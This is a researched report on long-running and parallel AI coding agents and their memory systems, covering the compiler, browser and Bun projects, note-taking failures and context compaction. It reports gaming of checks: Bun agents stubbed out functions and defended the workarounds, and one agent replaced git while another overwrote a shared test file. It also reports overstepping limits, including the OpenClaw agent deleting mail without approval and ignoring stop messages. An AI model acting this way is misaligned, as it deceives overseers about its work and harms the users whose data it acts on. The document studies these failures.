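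The evaluator still found large gaps. After the first build, users could not drag a sound clip along the timeline, although the specification required this. After the second, the record button switched on and off but captured nothing from the microphone. These are the same kind of mistake as the untested features of November 2025. Opus 4.6 could work for two hours without losing track of the task, but it still handed over features that looked finished but weren't.

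The final program worked, and its built-in agent could put together a short song, but the people who listened to it thought the music was poor. Claude cannot hear, so the evaluator could check that the controls worked but not how the music sounded.

Prabaker describes this run as costing about half as much as earlier ones, but the task was different, and Rajasekaran doesn't report running the game maker again with Opus 4.6, so it is unclear how much the new model and the simpler harness saved. The evaluator's scores can't answer that question either, because, as Prabaker says, they are not very comparable across runs or products. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) repeats Anthropic's results without an independent test.

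The examples are also all new applications. Wilson thinks the complete harness is suited mainly to new projects unless developers customise and test it heavily, because the evaluator would have to learn an existing product's technology and conventions. When asked about real use, Prabaker named no internal tool that the harness had built from start to finish. He said Anthropic had reused parts of it in developing Claude Code, for example by having one agent write a bug fix and another check it.

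## A compiler, a browser and a runtime written by many agents

Only one agent at a time wrote code for Anthropic's web applications, so no session could overwrite another's unfinished work. In three 2026 projects, groups of 16 to about 2,000 agents worked on the same program at once. Anthropic's agents wrote a compiler, which translates C programs into processor instructions. Agents at Cursor, a programming-tools company, wrote a web browser. Jarred Sumner's agents translated Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a browser, from the language Zig to Rust.

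The agents in each project shared a repository, a folder whose history git records. The table gives the makers' own figures, from Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* and Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). The peak number of browser agents comes from an interview with Lin that Willison published.

| | C compiler | Browser | Bun |
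|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two weeks | Close to a week | 11 days |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents | 16 at once, nearly 2,000 sessions | Hundreds at once, about 2,000 at the peak | Up to 64 at once, in about 50 workflows |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | Not published | About $165,000 |
| Code | 100,000 lines | More than 1 million lines | More than 1 million lines added |
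| Read at the start | READMEs and progress files | An assigned task and a scratch file | A translation guide and a table of memory rules |
| Division of tasks | Agents claim tasks with lock files | Planner agents assign tasks | A script assigns files, errors or tests |
| Main check | Test suites and an existing compiler | A judge agent | Bun's existing tests |

### Sixteen agents and a folder of lock files

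Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran each agent in a loop that started a new Claude Code session whenever the last one ended. Every session began in a fresh container, an isolated working environment, with its own copy of the repository. He told the agents to keep detailed READMEs and progress files like those in the web application projects. When stuck on a bug, an agent often kept a running list of failed approaches.

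No agent directed the others. To claim a task, an agent added a lock file, such as parse_if_statement.txt, to a folder called current_tasks. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to pick another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes with its own, sent the result to the shared repository and deleted its lock file. Agents often changed the same lines, but Claude could usually resolve these conflicts.

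Carlini set the goal and part of the design, and put most of his effort into the tests. He limited their output to a few lines because long logs would fill the context window. Claude also can't tell how much time has passed and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. The agents never had to wait for a person, but Carlini kept improving the tests while they worked, adding one when he noticed a new kind of mistake.

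### GCC as a reference for the Linux kernel

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. Once 99% of the tests passed, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program. The agents then moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which is a single large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents were no more useful than one.

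Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that can build the kernel. His test harness compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled by Claude's compiler were sound. If it failed, the harness switched some of those files to GCC and tried again. If Claude's compiler mistranslated one of 64 files, for example, halving the suspect group each time would find it in six trials. Because the selection was random, different agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search.

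### New features that broke old ones

Near the end of the project, Claude often broke existing functions when it added new ones. Carlini set up continuous integration, which tests every change, and enforced the results more strictly so that new commits could not break working code. The problem seems to have persisted. He reports that he tried hard to fix the remaining limitations but only partly succeeded, because new features and fixes kept breaking old ones. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of Opus 4.6's abilities.

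The fast test option may have let some breakages through. Each agent had its own random sample of the tests, which stayed the same so that the agent could recognise a new failure. If 16 agents each run a fixed 10% of the tests, the probability that a given test is in nobody's sample is

0.9^16 ≈ 0.19, or about 19%.

With 1% samples, it is about 85%. A full run would still reveal the breakage, but perhaps only after other agents had built on the faulty change.

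A later compiler avoided this problem in a small test. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes jcc, a C compiler of about 249,000 lines that agents wrote from scratch. The researchers tested jcc on 100 randomly generated C programs, comparing each program's output with its output when compiled by Clang, another established compiler. At first, 61 programs passed, six ran but gave wrong results, and 29 failed to compile because of one type of fault. Repairs fixed all six wrong results and 26 of the 29 compilation failures, and the original 61 still passed. But the agents made these repairs in response to the same 100 programs, so the result is weak evidence of how jcc handles others.

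### Outside tests of the C compiler

harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports an attempt to build the Linux kernel with Claude's compiler. It compiled all 2,844 C files without an error. Linking them into one program then failed with about 40,784 undefined references, because the compiler had written some of the connecting information incorrectly. Carlini made his demonstration video with GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain why his kernel booted and this one did not.

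The same tester used Claude's compiler to build SQLite, a widely used database. The compiled database returned the right answers and passed all five crash tests, but a benchmark that took 10.3 seconds with GCC's optimisations switched off took 2 hours and 6 minutes. One query accounted for about 98% of that time, and the remaining operations were roughly ten times slower than with GCC. Turning on optimisation made no difference because Claude's compiler ignored the setting.

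The tester attributes the slow query to poor use of the processor's registers, its fastest storage, which made each step about four times slower. That cannot explain a query that took 158,000 times as long. The tester estimates that the query takes about a billion steps, but GCC's version finished in 0.047 seconds, which is too short for that many. The two versions were probably doing different work. If so, the slow version of the database had a fault that left every answer correct, so tests that compare only answers could not detect it.

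Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found a much smaller gap on another program, a simulator of a simple theoretical computer. The version built with Claude's compiler was 2.76 times slower than GCC's optimised version and 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised one.

The compiler also failed on the first example in its own README, a program that prints "Hello world", on new installations of two common versions of Linux, because it did not look in the right folder for standard files. The test suites, where it had a 99% pass rate, did not catch this error.

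In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who created the LLVM compiler framework, examined the source code and its history. He calls the compiler a competent textbook implementation, but several design choices seemed to him aimed at passing the tests rather than at handling C programs in general, and he expects it to do badly outside its test suite. He also thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of LLVM and GCC from its training data into Rust. The agents had no internet access, but their training had already given them a great deal of information about the task, as it had for Claude playing Pokémon.

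### Planners and workers at Cursor

Cursor first tried and failed to coordinate its agents through a shared file with locks. Lin writes that agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. The difference from Anthropic's lock files may be that Cursor's agents had to wait for one shared file, while an agent at Anthropic could choose another task.

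Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent read it. This was more reliable, but agents of equal rank avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. In the design that worked, planner agents explored the code, created tasks and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker agent completed its assigned task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin still needed these fresh starts to keep agents from drifting or fixating on one approach.

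Each agent also kept notes in a scratch file that it updated often, according to *FastRender*, second-brain-nuxt.vercel.app's summary of the interview with Lin. Cursor tried adding an agent to check quality and resolve conflicts, but dropped it because it slowed the others down.

### The browser's claims and its code

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced in January 2026, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." He said it had more than 3 million lines of code and "kind of works". Lin wrote that it had more than 1 million lines in 1,000 files.

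On 16 January, emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed out that Cursor had provided no working version, build instructions or reproducible demonstration. Its author tried to compile the code and found it was far from compiling. The post argues that anyone who claims to have built a browser should at least show that it compiles and can load a basic web page.

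A working version appeared soon afterwards. By 23 January, Willison had tried the browser himself, and *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) refers readers to his screenshots. Both findings can be right, because a repository with about 30,000 commits may build on one day and not on another. Cursor had also accepted a small, steady rate of errors because requiring every commit to be correct held up the other agents.

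Lin later wrote in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the browser was never meant for outside use and that his team expected imperfections. He called the result "almost entirely runnable" and said agents had made the vast majority of the commits. He also said the system ran for a week without interruption, so it is unclear when people made the other commits and how much those mattered.

The critic from emsh.cat then built a browser with a single Codex agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, reports that the browser took three days to build, had 20,000 lines of Rust and could display real web pages. Willison puts Cursor's browser at about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many. The two browsers probably don't have the same features, and a person directed the single agent throughout. But the comparison shows that the number of lines is a poor measure of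 progress.

### Bun from Zig to Rust

Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and a long history of memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would reject. He ported Bun to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026.

Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Bun's Zig code into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into PORTING.md, a guide of about 600 lines. Other agents produced LIFETIMES.tsv, a table that records how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Every later agent worked from these two files, so an error in either could have affected the whole port. Reviewer agents checked both, and Sumner read them too. He then tested the process on three of the 1,448 files.

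About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another. One used a git command that sets unfinished changes aside, another brought changes back, and a third deleted everything not yet committed. The disk didn't have room for all 64 agents to have their own copy of the repository, so Sumner set up four copies with 16 agents each and allowed the agents to use git only to commit specific files. The agents needed no locks because a script gave each one its own work.

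For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change without the writer's reasoning and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. The completed translation had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the script divided among the agents. Some agents, told to make everything compile, replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to defend their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

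Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. The number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23 in two days. By 14 May, the whole test suite passed on all six platforms. On Debian Linux, it ran 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. Sumner confirmed that the tests ran and says that nobody skipped or deleted any.

He intervened often during the port. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and, when something went wrong, had Claude change the workflow instead of correcting the code by hand. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks a similar port needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

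After the merge, users and developers found 19 regressions, which the team has fixed. The Zig code stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, but one regression arose because an agent wrote 64 as a placeholder in the Rust version, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right value. No later session did, and the maximum number of names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. The comment was correct and was next to the number, but no test failed, so nothing prompted an agent to act on it.

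By Sumner's count, the port also fixed 128 bugs that were in the last Zig release. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Outside evidence is limited. Willison found the version number of the unreleased Rust edition inside his copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that Anthropic already uses it but isn't evidence of its quality.

### How a failing test corrects a wrong note

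Suppose an agent repairs the C compiler's handling of bit-fields, which pack several small numbers into one unit of memory. It writes in the progress file that all bit-field tests pass, although one still fails. The agent in the next session believes the note, but it still finds the failure when it runs the tests and can start on the repair.

A progress file records what an agent concluded in an earlier session, but tests check the current code and can expose a false entry. Such an entry therefore does less damage than Gemini's goal of finding the Tea, which no result in the game clearly contradicted. Tests also make up for missing notes, because an unfixed bug makes the same test fail again even if no one recorded it.

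The correction works only for claims that a test covers. If an agent notes that an approach to a bug doesn't work, no test will check whether that is true. If the note is wrong, it can keep later sessions from trying the right solution, as a wrong note about a wall could have in Claude's Pokémon game.

The result must also be genuine. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes an agent that replaced the git program on a shared computer, so later checks used the altered version. In another case, an agent overwrote a test file in a folder it shared with others. Agents that can change the tests or the machine they run on can produce a false result that matches a false note.

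In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel agents spent six weeks translating CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, from the proof language Rocq to another called Lean, finishing in autumn 2026. The original compiler gave the researchers an especially exact reference for checking the port. They ran both compilers on 18,807 programs and compared the code after each of nine internal stages, so that an error would show up at the stage where it arose. The code was identical to the last byte every time. Across all 22,062 test records, the results differed in 37. Two of these differences came from programs whose behavior the C language does not define, and 35 came from combining code made by compilers with different conventions.

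These tests could not show whether the Lean proof establishes the same result as the original. An agent could translate the compiler perfectly and still misstate the theorem, so the researchers checked the theorem statements by auditing the source separately.

### Design, upkeep and work without a reference

Passing tests is also weak evidence of good design. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) cites studies in which generated code passed every unit test but still had hidden bugs and security flaws. Code also varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code written by five agents and by people, and found that Claude Code's was the most deeply nested but had more comments than most. No agent was best on all four measures, and most of the differences were small.

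In the compiler project, Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code and another to criticise the design, yet he still rated the code well below an expert's. The Bun port kept an architecture designed by people, and Sumner says his team finds the Rust code familiar because it follows the Zig version so closely. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", which allow operations that Rust cannot check for memory errors, and the team expects to reduce this share gradually. Sumner's account covers less than two months after the merge, so it can't show how hard the code will be to maintain over several years.

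Parallel work adds to the upkeep. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) replayed 747 pairs of overlapping changes and found that 19.8% of pairs from the same agent conflicted, compared with 41.7% of pairs from different agents. The study counted only changes that git could not combine, so it left out changes that merge without a conflict but are incompatible, which only a test or a careful reader would notice.

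Some work outside ordinary software can also be checked against a reference. *Long-running Agents* (2026) mentions a physics program that Opus 4.6 wrote over a few days, with results that agreed with an established program's to within 1%. The browser could be checked against published web standards, and a person could look at its pages, but Lin describes no test suite that every change had to pass. An agent running a shop has even less to check its work against. Luna's falling bank balance showed that something was wrong with the store, but not whether the cause was the stock, the prices or the staffing.

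## Assistants that record a lesson and repeat the mistake

A failing test can correct a wrong note only if someone runs it. In *Memory Isn't Learning*, Christopher Meiklejohn (2026) describes a project in which nobody ran such a test. He was building an app for concertgoers with Claude, which had a file of standing instructions, CLAUDE.md, and a memory system for saving lessons for later sessions. By late March 2026, both were full of warnings about Claude's earlier mistakes, but Claude was still making similar ones.

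One feature was supposed to check every minute whether a concert had started and, if so, mark it as live. Claude's code expected a date like 2026-03-21, but the software connecting the program to the database supplied 2026-03-21T00:00:00Z. Every minute, the program failed to read the date and logged an error. The feature had done nothing for 24 hours when a concert that Meiklejohn was following was not marked as live.

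An emergency repair made the database return the dates as plain text. The next day, Claude wrote a companion feature to mark concerts as finished. Claude copied the original mistake into the new code and removed the repair from the old code, so both features failed. Another repair, eight minutes later, changed how both features read dates but left the plain-text instruction in the older one. That feature failed again, and nobody noticed for two days. The project got tests that ran both features on a real database only after this failure. Meiklejohn counts five occurrences of the bug in his introduction and four in his detailed account.

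### Which lessons were on file

The table compares the later mistakes with the notes Claude had at the time, as far as Meiklejohn's account gives the order of events.

| Mistake | Relevant lesson on file |
|---|---|
| Claude copies the date bug and removes the repair | None mentioned |
| Claude repairs only one of the two features completely | None mentioned; afterwards, Meiklejohn adds a rule to "verify runtime behavior, not just code correctness" |
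| Days later, Claude merges a repair to the search page without waiting for the tests | None; Claude had saved no note about the earlier rushed repairs |
| Claude puts another change straight into the main version of the code | None mentioned; afterwards, Claude saves a note against doing this |

Most of these were therefore failures to write the lesson down before Claude needed it. Meiklejohn concludes more broadly that Claude's notes accumulate without changing its behavior. He writes that Claude saved a note against changing the main version directly and then made such a change in the same session, but his step-by-step account puts the note after the change. He also says the memory system prevented zero mistakes, but that number is hard to know because a prevented mistake leaves no incident to count.

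It is also unclear which notes Claude had in its context window. Claude Code normally loads CLAUDE.md at the start of a session, and by then the file had more than 500 lines. Claude could also read its saved lessons at the start, but Meiklejohn provides no session logs to show whether it did.

### Unread, unrecognised and outweighed lessons

An agent may record a lesson in a file and still repeat the mistake because it never opens the file, as happened with Luna's handbook. The remedy is to load the lesson when the agent needs it.

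A lesson can also be so general that the agent doesn't recognise when it applies. The fault on Meiklejohn's search page came from a filter that Claude had added to stop taps on a comment form from triggering the page behind it. The search results were also inside a form, so the filter blocked every tap on them. The existing tests checked the server's responses but not taps. An agent told to verify runtime behavior could have run those tests, seen them pass and believed it had followed the rule. Meiklejohn then added a narrower rule requiring browser tests for changes to core interactions. An agent can more easily tell when a narrow rule applies, but each rule covers fewer cases, which is one reason his file grew so long.

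An agent may also read the lesson, see that it applies and still do what it usually does. Habits from training can outweigh one line of text, and Claudius's return to discounts at the office shop may be an example. Another note is unlikely to help much then. A repository setting that rejects direct changes to the main version would work whether or not the agent remembers the rule against them.

When an agent repeats a mistake despite having recorded the lesson, a developer can look for the cause by first checking the log to see whether the lesson was in the context window. If it was, the developer can ask the agent, just before it acts, which of its rules apply. An agent that leaves out the rule has not recognised that it applies, while one that names the rule and then breaks it is probably following a habit. Because the question also reminds the agent of its rules, the agent may behave better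 in this test than in ordinary work.

### A "false completion" in the AI Village

Agents can also apply a recorded lesson where it does not belong. In the AI Village, a project run by the research initiative AI Digest, several models work together over long periods. They have shared goals, memory files, their own virtual computers and a group chat, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

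A first-hand account on LessWrong, *The Best Lack All Conviction*, traces a false belief through this chat. At 10:29 one morning, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a reader's question on its blog. At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it would answer the question on "my Substack" and claimed to have mentioned it earlier. Sonnet 4.5 then searched its own blog and could not find the question, which was on Opus 4.5's blog. At 10:54, Sonnet 4.5 told the chat, "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION DISCOVERED".

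Sonnet 4.5 had evidently been counting its false reports, and the label suggests that it treated the missing question as another one. The actual cause was that it had mistaken another agent's message for its own. If its notes record the incident as a false completion, it may check its finished work more carefully but confuse the two blogs again.

Another agent can also reinforce a false belief. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653, a blogger who follows the project, describes how Opus 4.5 wrongly came to believe that someone had hacked it. GLM-5.2, another model in the group, failed to consider that Opus 4.5 might have imagined the hack.

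In May 2026, the organisers told the agents to spend a day improving their memory. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that the agents independently settled on almost the same design, with tiered notes and executable "guard scripts". A script can enforce a rule more reliably than a note, if the agent runs it. One day is too short to show whether the agents made fewer mistakes afterwards.

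### How wrong examples spread

Some memory systems store complete records of earlier tasks instead of lessons, and the harness shows the agent the records most similar to its current task as examples. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three such agents, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and then attempted between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks.

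The researchers compared four rules for adding new records. The strictest rule admitted a result only if it matched the known answer or, for the car, came close enough to the correct path.

| Rule for adding records | Hospital records (accuracy) | Driving (success rate) | Network attacks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Add everything | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
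| Add what a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Add only results that pass the strict check | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

All three agents did worse when they added everything to memory than when they added nothing, though the difference was tiny for network attacks. Using a language model as judge helped a lot with hospital records, but the driving agent still did worse than it had with its starting memory. The strict rule did best for all three, but it needs an answer key, which an agent in real use does not have. Xiong and colleagues used the rule to stand in for a person who checks every result.

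The cause is a tendency they call experience-following. The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, whether or not that output was right. If the agent copies a mistake and the harness stores the result, the memory holds two wrong examples for later tasks. To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers gave the driving agent the same examples with the correct paths filled in. Under the two looser rules, the gap between this version and the ordinary agent widened over the run.

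A made-up calculation gives an idea of how far this can go. Suppose that an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong after seeing a correct example and 70% wrong after seeing a wrong one, and that the harness stores every result. If a share *p* of the stored examples is wrong, the agent's error rate is 0.1(1 − *p*) + 0.7*p*. The memory settles where new results contain the same share of errors as the old ones:

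*p* = 0.1 + 0.6*p*, so *p* = 0.25.

The agent ends up making mistakes in 25% of tasks instead of 10%. If a check keeps out four of every five wrong results and lets in all the correct ones, the error rate settles at about 11.5%.

Whether deleting bad examples helps also depends on the judge. In one experiment, the harness deleted an example if, over several uses, the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. With the strict check, this raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.33% to 67.67%. With a language model as judge, accuracy fell from 60.67% to 53.08%, well below that of an agent that had added no examples. The judge sometimes marked good results as failures, so the harness deleted useful examples.

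These agents followed their memory too readily, which is almost the opposite of the problem Claude had in Meiklejohn's project. An example may be easier to follow than a rule because it shows the action, while the agent has to work out how a rule applies to the task. If so, adding a worked example to a lesson would make it more effective, but also more harmful if the example is wrong.

### Notes that shrink in one rewrite

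Correct lessons can disappear when the model rewrites its notes. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, observed this with Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model rewrites all its notes after every task. They tested it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, file and other apps. After 60 tasks, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without notes.

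The researchers call this context collapse. A single bad rewrite removed almost everything, which is more abrupt than the small, steady loss in the earlier calculation about 500 summaries. They report one case in detail, so it is unclear how often this happens.

The ACE method stores each lesson as a separate entry with an ID number and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. After each task, one call to the model extracts lessons from the attempt and another turns them into short entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the notes, so the model never has to reproduce the existing entries. A later step merges entries with similar meanings.

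On AppWorld's standard tasks, ACE raised accuracy from 63.7% to 76.2%. When Zhang and colleagues let the model rewrite the notes in full but kept the rest of the method, accuracy reached only 67.3%. About 70% of the gain therefore depended on adding lessons one at a time.

ACE labelled terms in financial documents as well with its notes limited to 10,000 tokens as with a limit of 100,000. This supports controlled pruning over full rewriting, though this test used different tasks from the one in which the notes collapsed.

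ACE also needs reliable feedback. The model alone labelled 70.7% of the financial terms correctly. When it updated its notes as it worked, accuracy rose to 76.7% if it saw the correct answers and fell to 67.3% if it didn't. In another experiment, accuracy was 78.3% with no harmful updates, 76.1% when one update in five was deliberately harmful, and 66.7% when every update was. So a set of separate entries can tolerate some bad lessons if most of the others are sound.

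### Tests over a series of tasks

Many memory benchmarks only check whether an agent can recall facts from a fixed history. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) criticises this because an agent can recall a fact without acting any better. It argues that current agents repeat the same errors and do not reliably improve over long deployments.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) measures improvement more directly. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 professional roles and have five levels each. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best combination passed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five in 28 of the 120 tasks (23.3%). Some of the gain from feedback may come from correcting work on the current task, which is easier than applying a lesson to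 a new one.

Anthropic has tested agents on CL-Bench, in which a model answers questions about a database and has to derive rules from its wrong answers. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's research, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only untested guesses, while Claude Opus 5 was the first model to complete the whole process from wrong answers to checked rules. Its notes also contained earlier answers and warnings about traps. Checking a guess before storing it reduces the risk that the agent will follow a false rule for the remaining questions.

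The same research is relevant to Meiklejohn's 500 lines, which he describes as a record of every way Claude had failed. Models benefited less from memory when Anthropic instructed them to record only their failures than when they decided for themselves what to write down.

### Dreaming, a scheduled review of past sessions

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent taking notes has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what will come next. A later review can take results into account, because by then the agent has often used the notes. Anthropic calls its version of this review "dreaming" and introduced it on 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It is part of Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic supplies and runs the harness for developers. Other vendors also sell memory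 features, and Red Hat's *From context to dreams* (2026) mentions those of LangGraph and OpenClaw.

A review runs separately from the agent's normal work. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the model reads an existing set of notes and up to 100 past sessions, removes duplicates and outdated entries, and writes a new set, leaving the old one unchanged. Developers can let the new notes take effect automatically or approve the changes first, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The review can cover sessions from several agents, so the model can find recurring mistakes that no single agent would notice.

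A review of this kind could have helped Meiklejohn. A reviewer who read the March sessions together would have seen that the date bug returned several times and that nobody had run the code on a real database. The reviewer could then have written the note that Claude never saved. A review would help less with the agent's habits, because the agent would still have to follow the note.

A review can also correct false notes. In a Pokémon run that 杨 describes, Claude recorded the wrong position for a building, followed the note and kept walking in circles. During dreaming, the model compared the note with the original log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. Claude later got through that part of the game.

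Dreaming also selects the most useful notes for the harness to load at the start of every session. 杨 reports that loading too much makes the model worse at following instructions, so a review that keeps adding notes to this set without removing others could produce a file like Meiklejohn's CLAUDE.md.

The published gains come from Anthropic's customers. Harvey, which uses the service for legal work, reported completion rates about six times higher with dreaming in its own tests, so its agents must have completed at most about one task in six without it. Some of what the agents learned to remember was how to work around problems with particular file types and tools, and a few such problems could block many tasks.

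Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* quotes Rakuten as reporting 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% lower latency with memory in general, not dreaming specifically. Wisedocs, which checks documents, reported 30% faster verification. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks or the original error rates, and neither page describes a controlled comparison, so these results can't be compared with those of Xiong or Zhang.

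### How a wrong merge would spread

A wrong note usually misleads only the agents that read it, but dreaming can spread the mistake to every agent that shares the memory. Suppose one agent notes that supplier A's invoices include tax, and another notes that supplier B's do not. If the two notes are mistakenly merged as duplicates during a review, into "supplier invoices include tax", every agent that reads the new notes will wrongly deduct tax from B's prices.

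If 20 agents share these notes and each works through five sessions a day, 100 sessions could follow the false rule before the next nightly review, which is also the most one review can cover. Anthropic designed dreaming to find procedures that agents converge on. Here the agents would all agree because they had read the same sentence, and the review could wrongly count their agreement as confirmation. It would be more likely to find the error if the logs also contained a result from outside, such as a complaint from supplier B about an underpayment.

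The reviewer is a language model, so Xiong and colleagues' results with a language model as judge indicate its reliability better than their results with an answer key. Like Dynamic Cheatsheet, Dreaming produces a new set of notes in one operation, so it could lose details in the same way.

Developers can limit the damage. Anthropic's memory system records which agent and session produced each note, and it can restore an earlier version. A developer who approves changes before they take effect could ask why a rule about two suppliers no longer names either of them. But restoring the old notes does not undo the wrong payments or change the 100 session logs. Another review of those logs may produce the same false rule, so the developer would also have to exclude them or add a correction.

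## Agents that lose an instruction or change their goal

An agent that loses a fact usually performs worse, but one that loses a user's instruction may do something the user has forbidden. This reportedly happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory. OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was running, deleted mail from her inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval (Fortune, 2026, citing her X post of 23 February).

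### How the inbox agent lost its instruction

The agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when Yue asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to her description, which Willison reprints, she added, "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue gave her instruction only in the chat. Everything the agent read from the inbox went into the same context window as the instruction. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue says the agent lost her instruction at that point.

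Nobody has published the summary, but the agent's next steps suggest that the summary kept the aim of clearing old mail and a list of messages to spare. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* quotes the agent's plan to trash everything "older than Feb 15 that isn't already in my keep list". Yue's restriction was an exception in a job that otherwise allowed archiving. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) lists exceptions to general rules among the details that compression discards first.

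The agent had little chance of noticing that the rule was missing. A summary doesn't mark what it leaves out, and this one presumably described a sensible task. An agent that has forgotten a password finds out when it tries to log in, but one that has forgotten a rule against deleting mail can still delete mail, so nothing prompts it to look for the rule.

Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., Yue sent three messages telling the agent to stop. The agent continued until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes. Readers told her that OpenClaw is programmed to halt on a plain "stop", but her messages all used other wording, such as "STOP OPENCLAW". By its own account, the agent had trashed and archived hundreds of emails.

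Yue's explanation is plausible but unproven. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so the reply doesn't show whether the summary had kept it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the three later messages, though the harness may not have passed them on while commands were running. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had deleted instructions to be proactive from the agent's files, but said she might have missed some.

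### The same mistake in 30 of 100 reruns

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting on them. At 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted the run and sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted mail in 30. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the instruction, and in 28 of the 75 (37%) where it did not. One summary changed the task to deleting promotional mail and spam.

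*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After one compaction, the models broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never been given the rules. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

To check that the missing rule was the cause, Chen gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule in 60% of runs. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never broke it. How often GLM-5.1 broke the rules also depended on which model wrote the summary. It broke them in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

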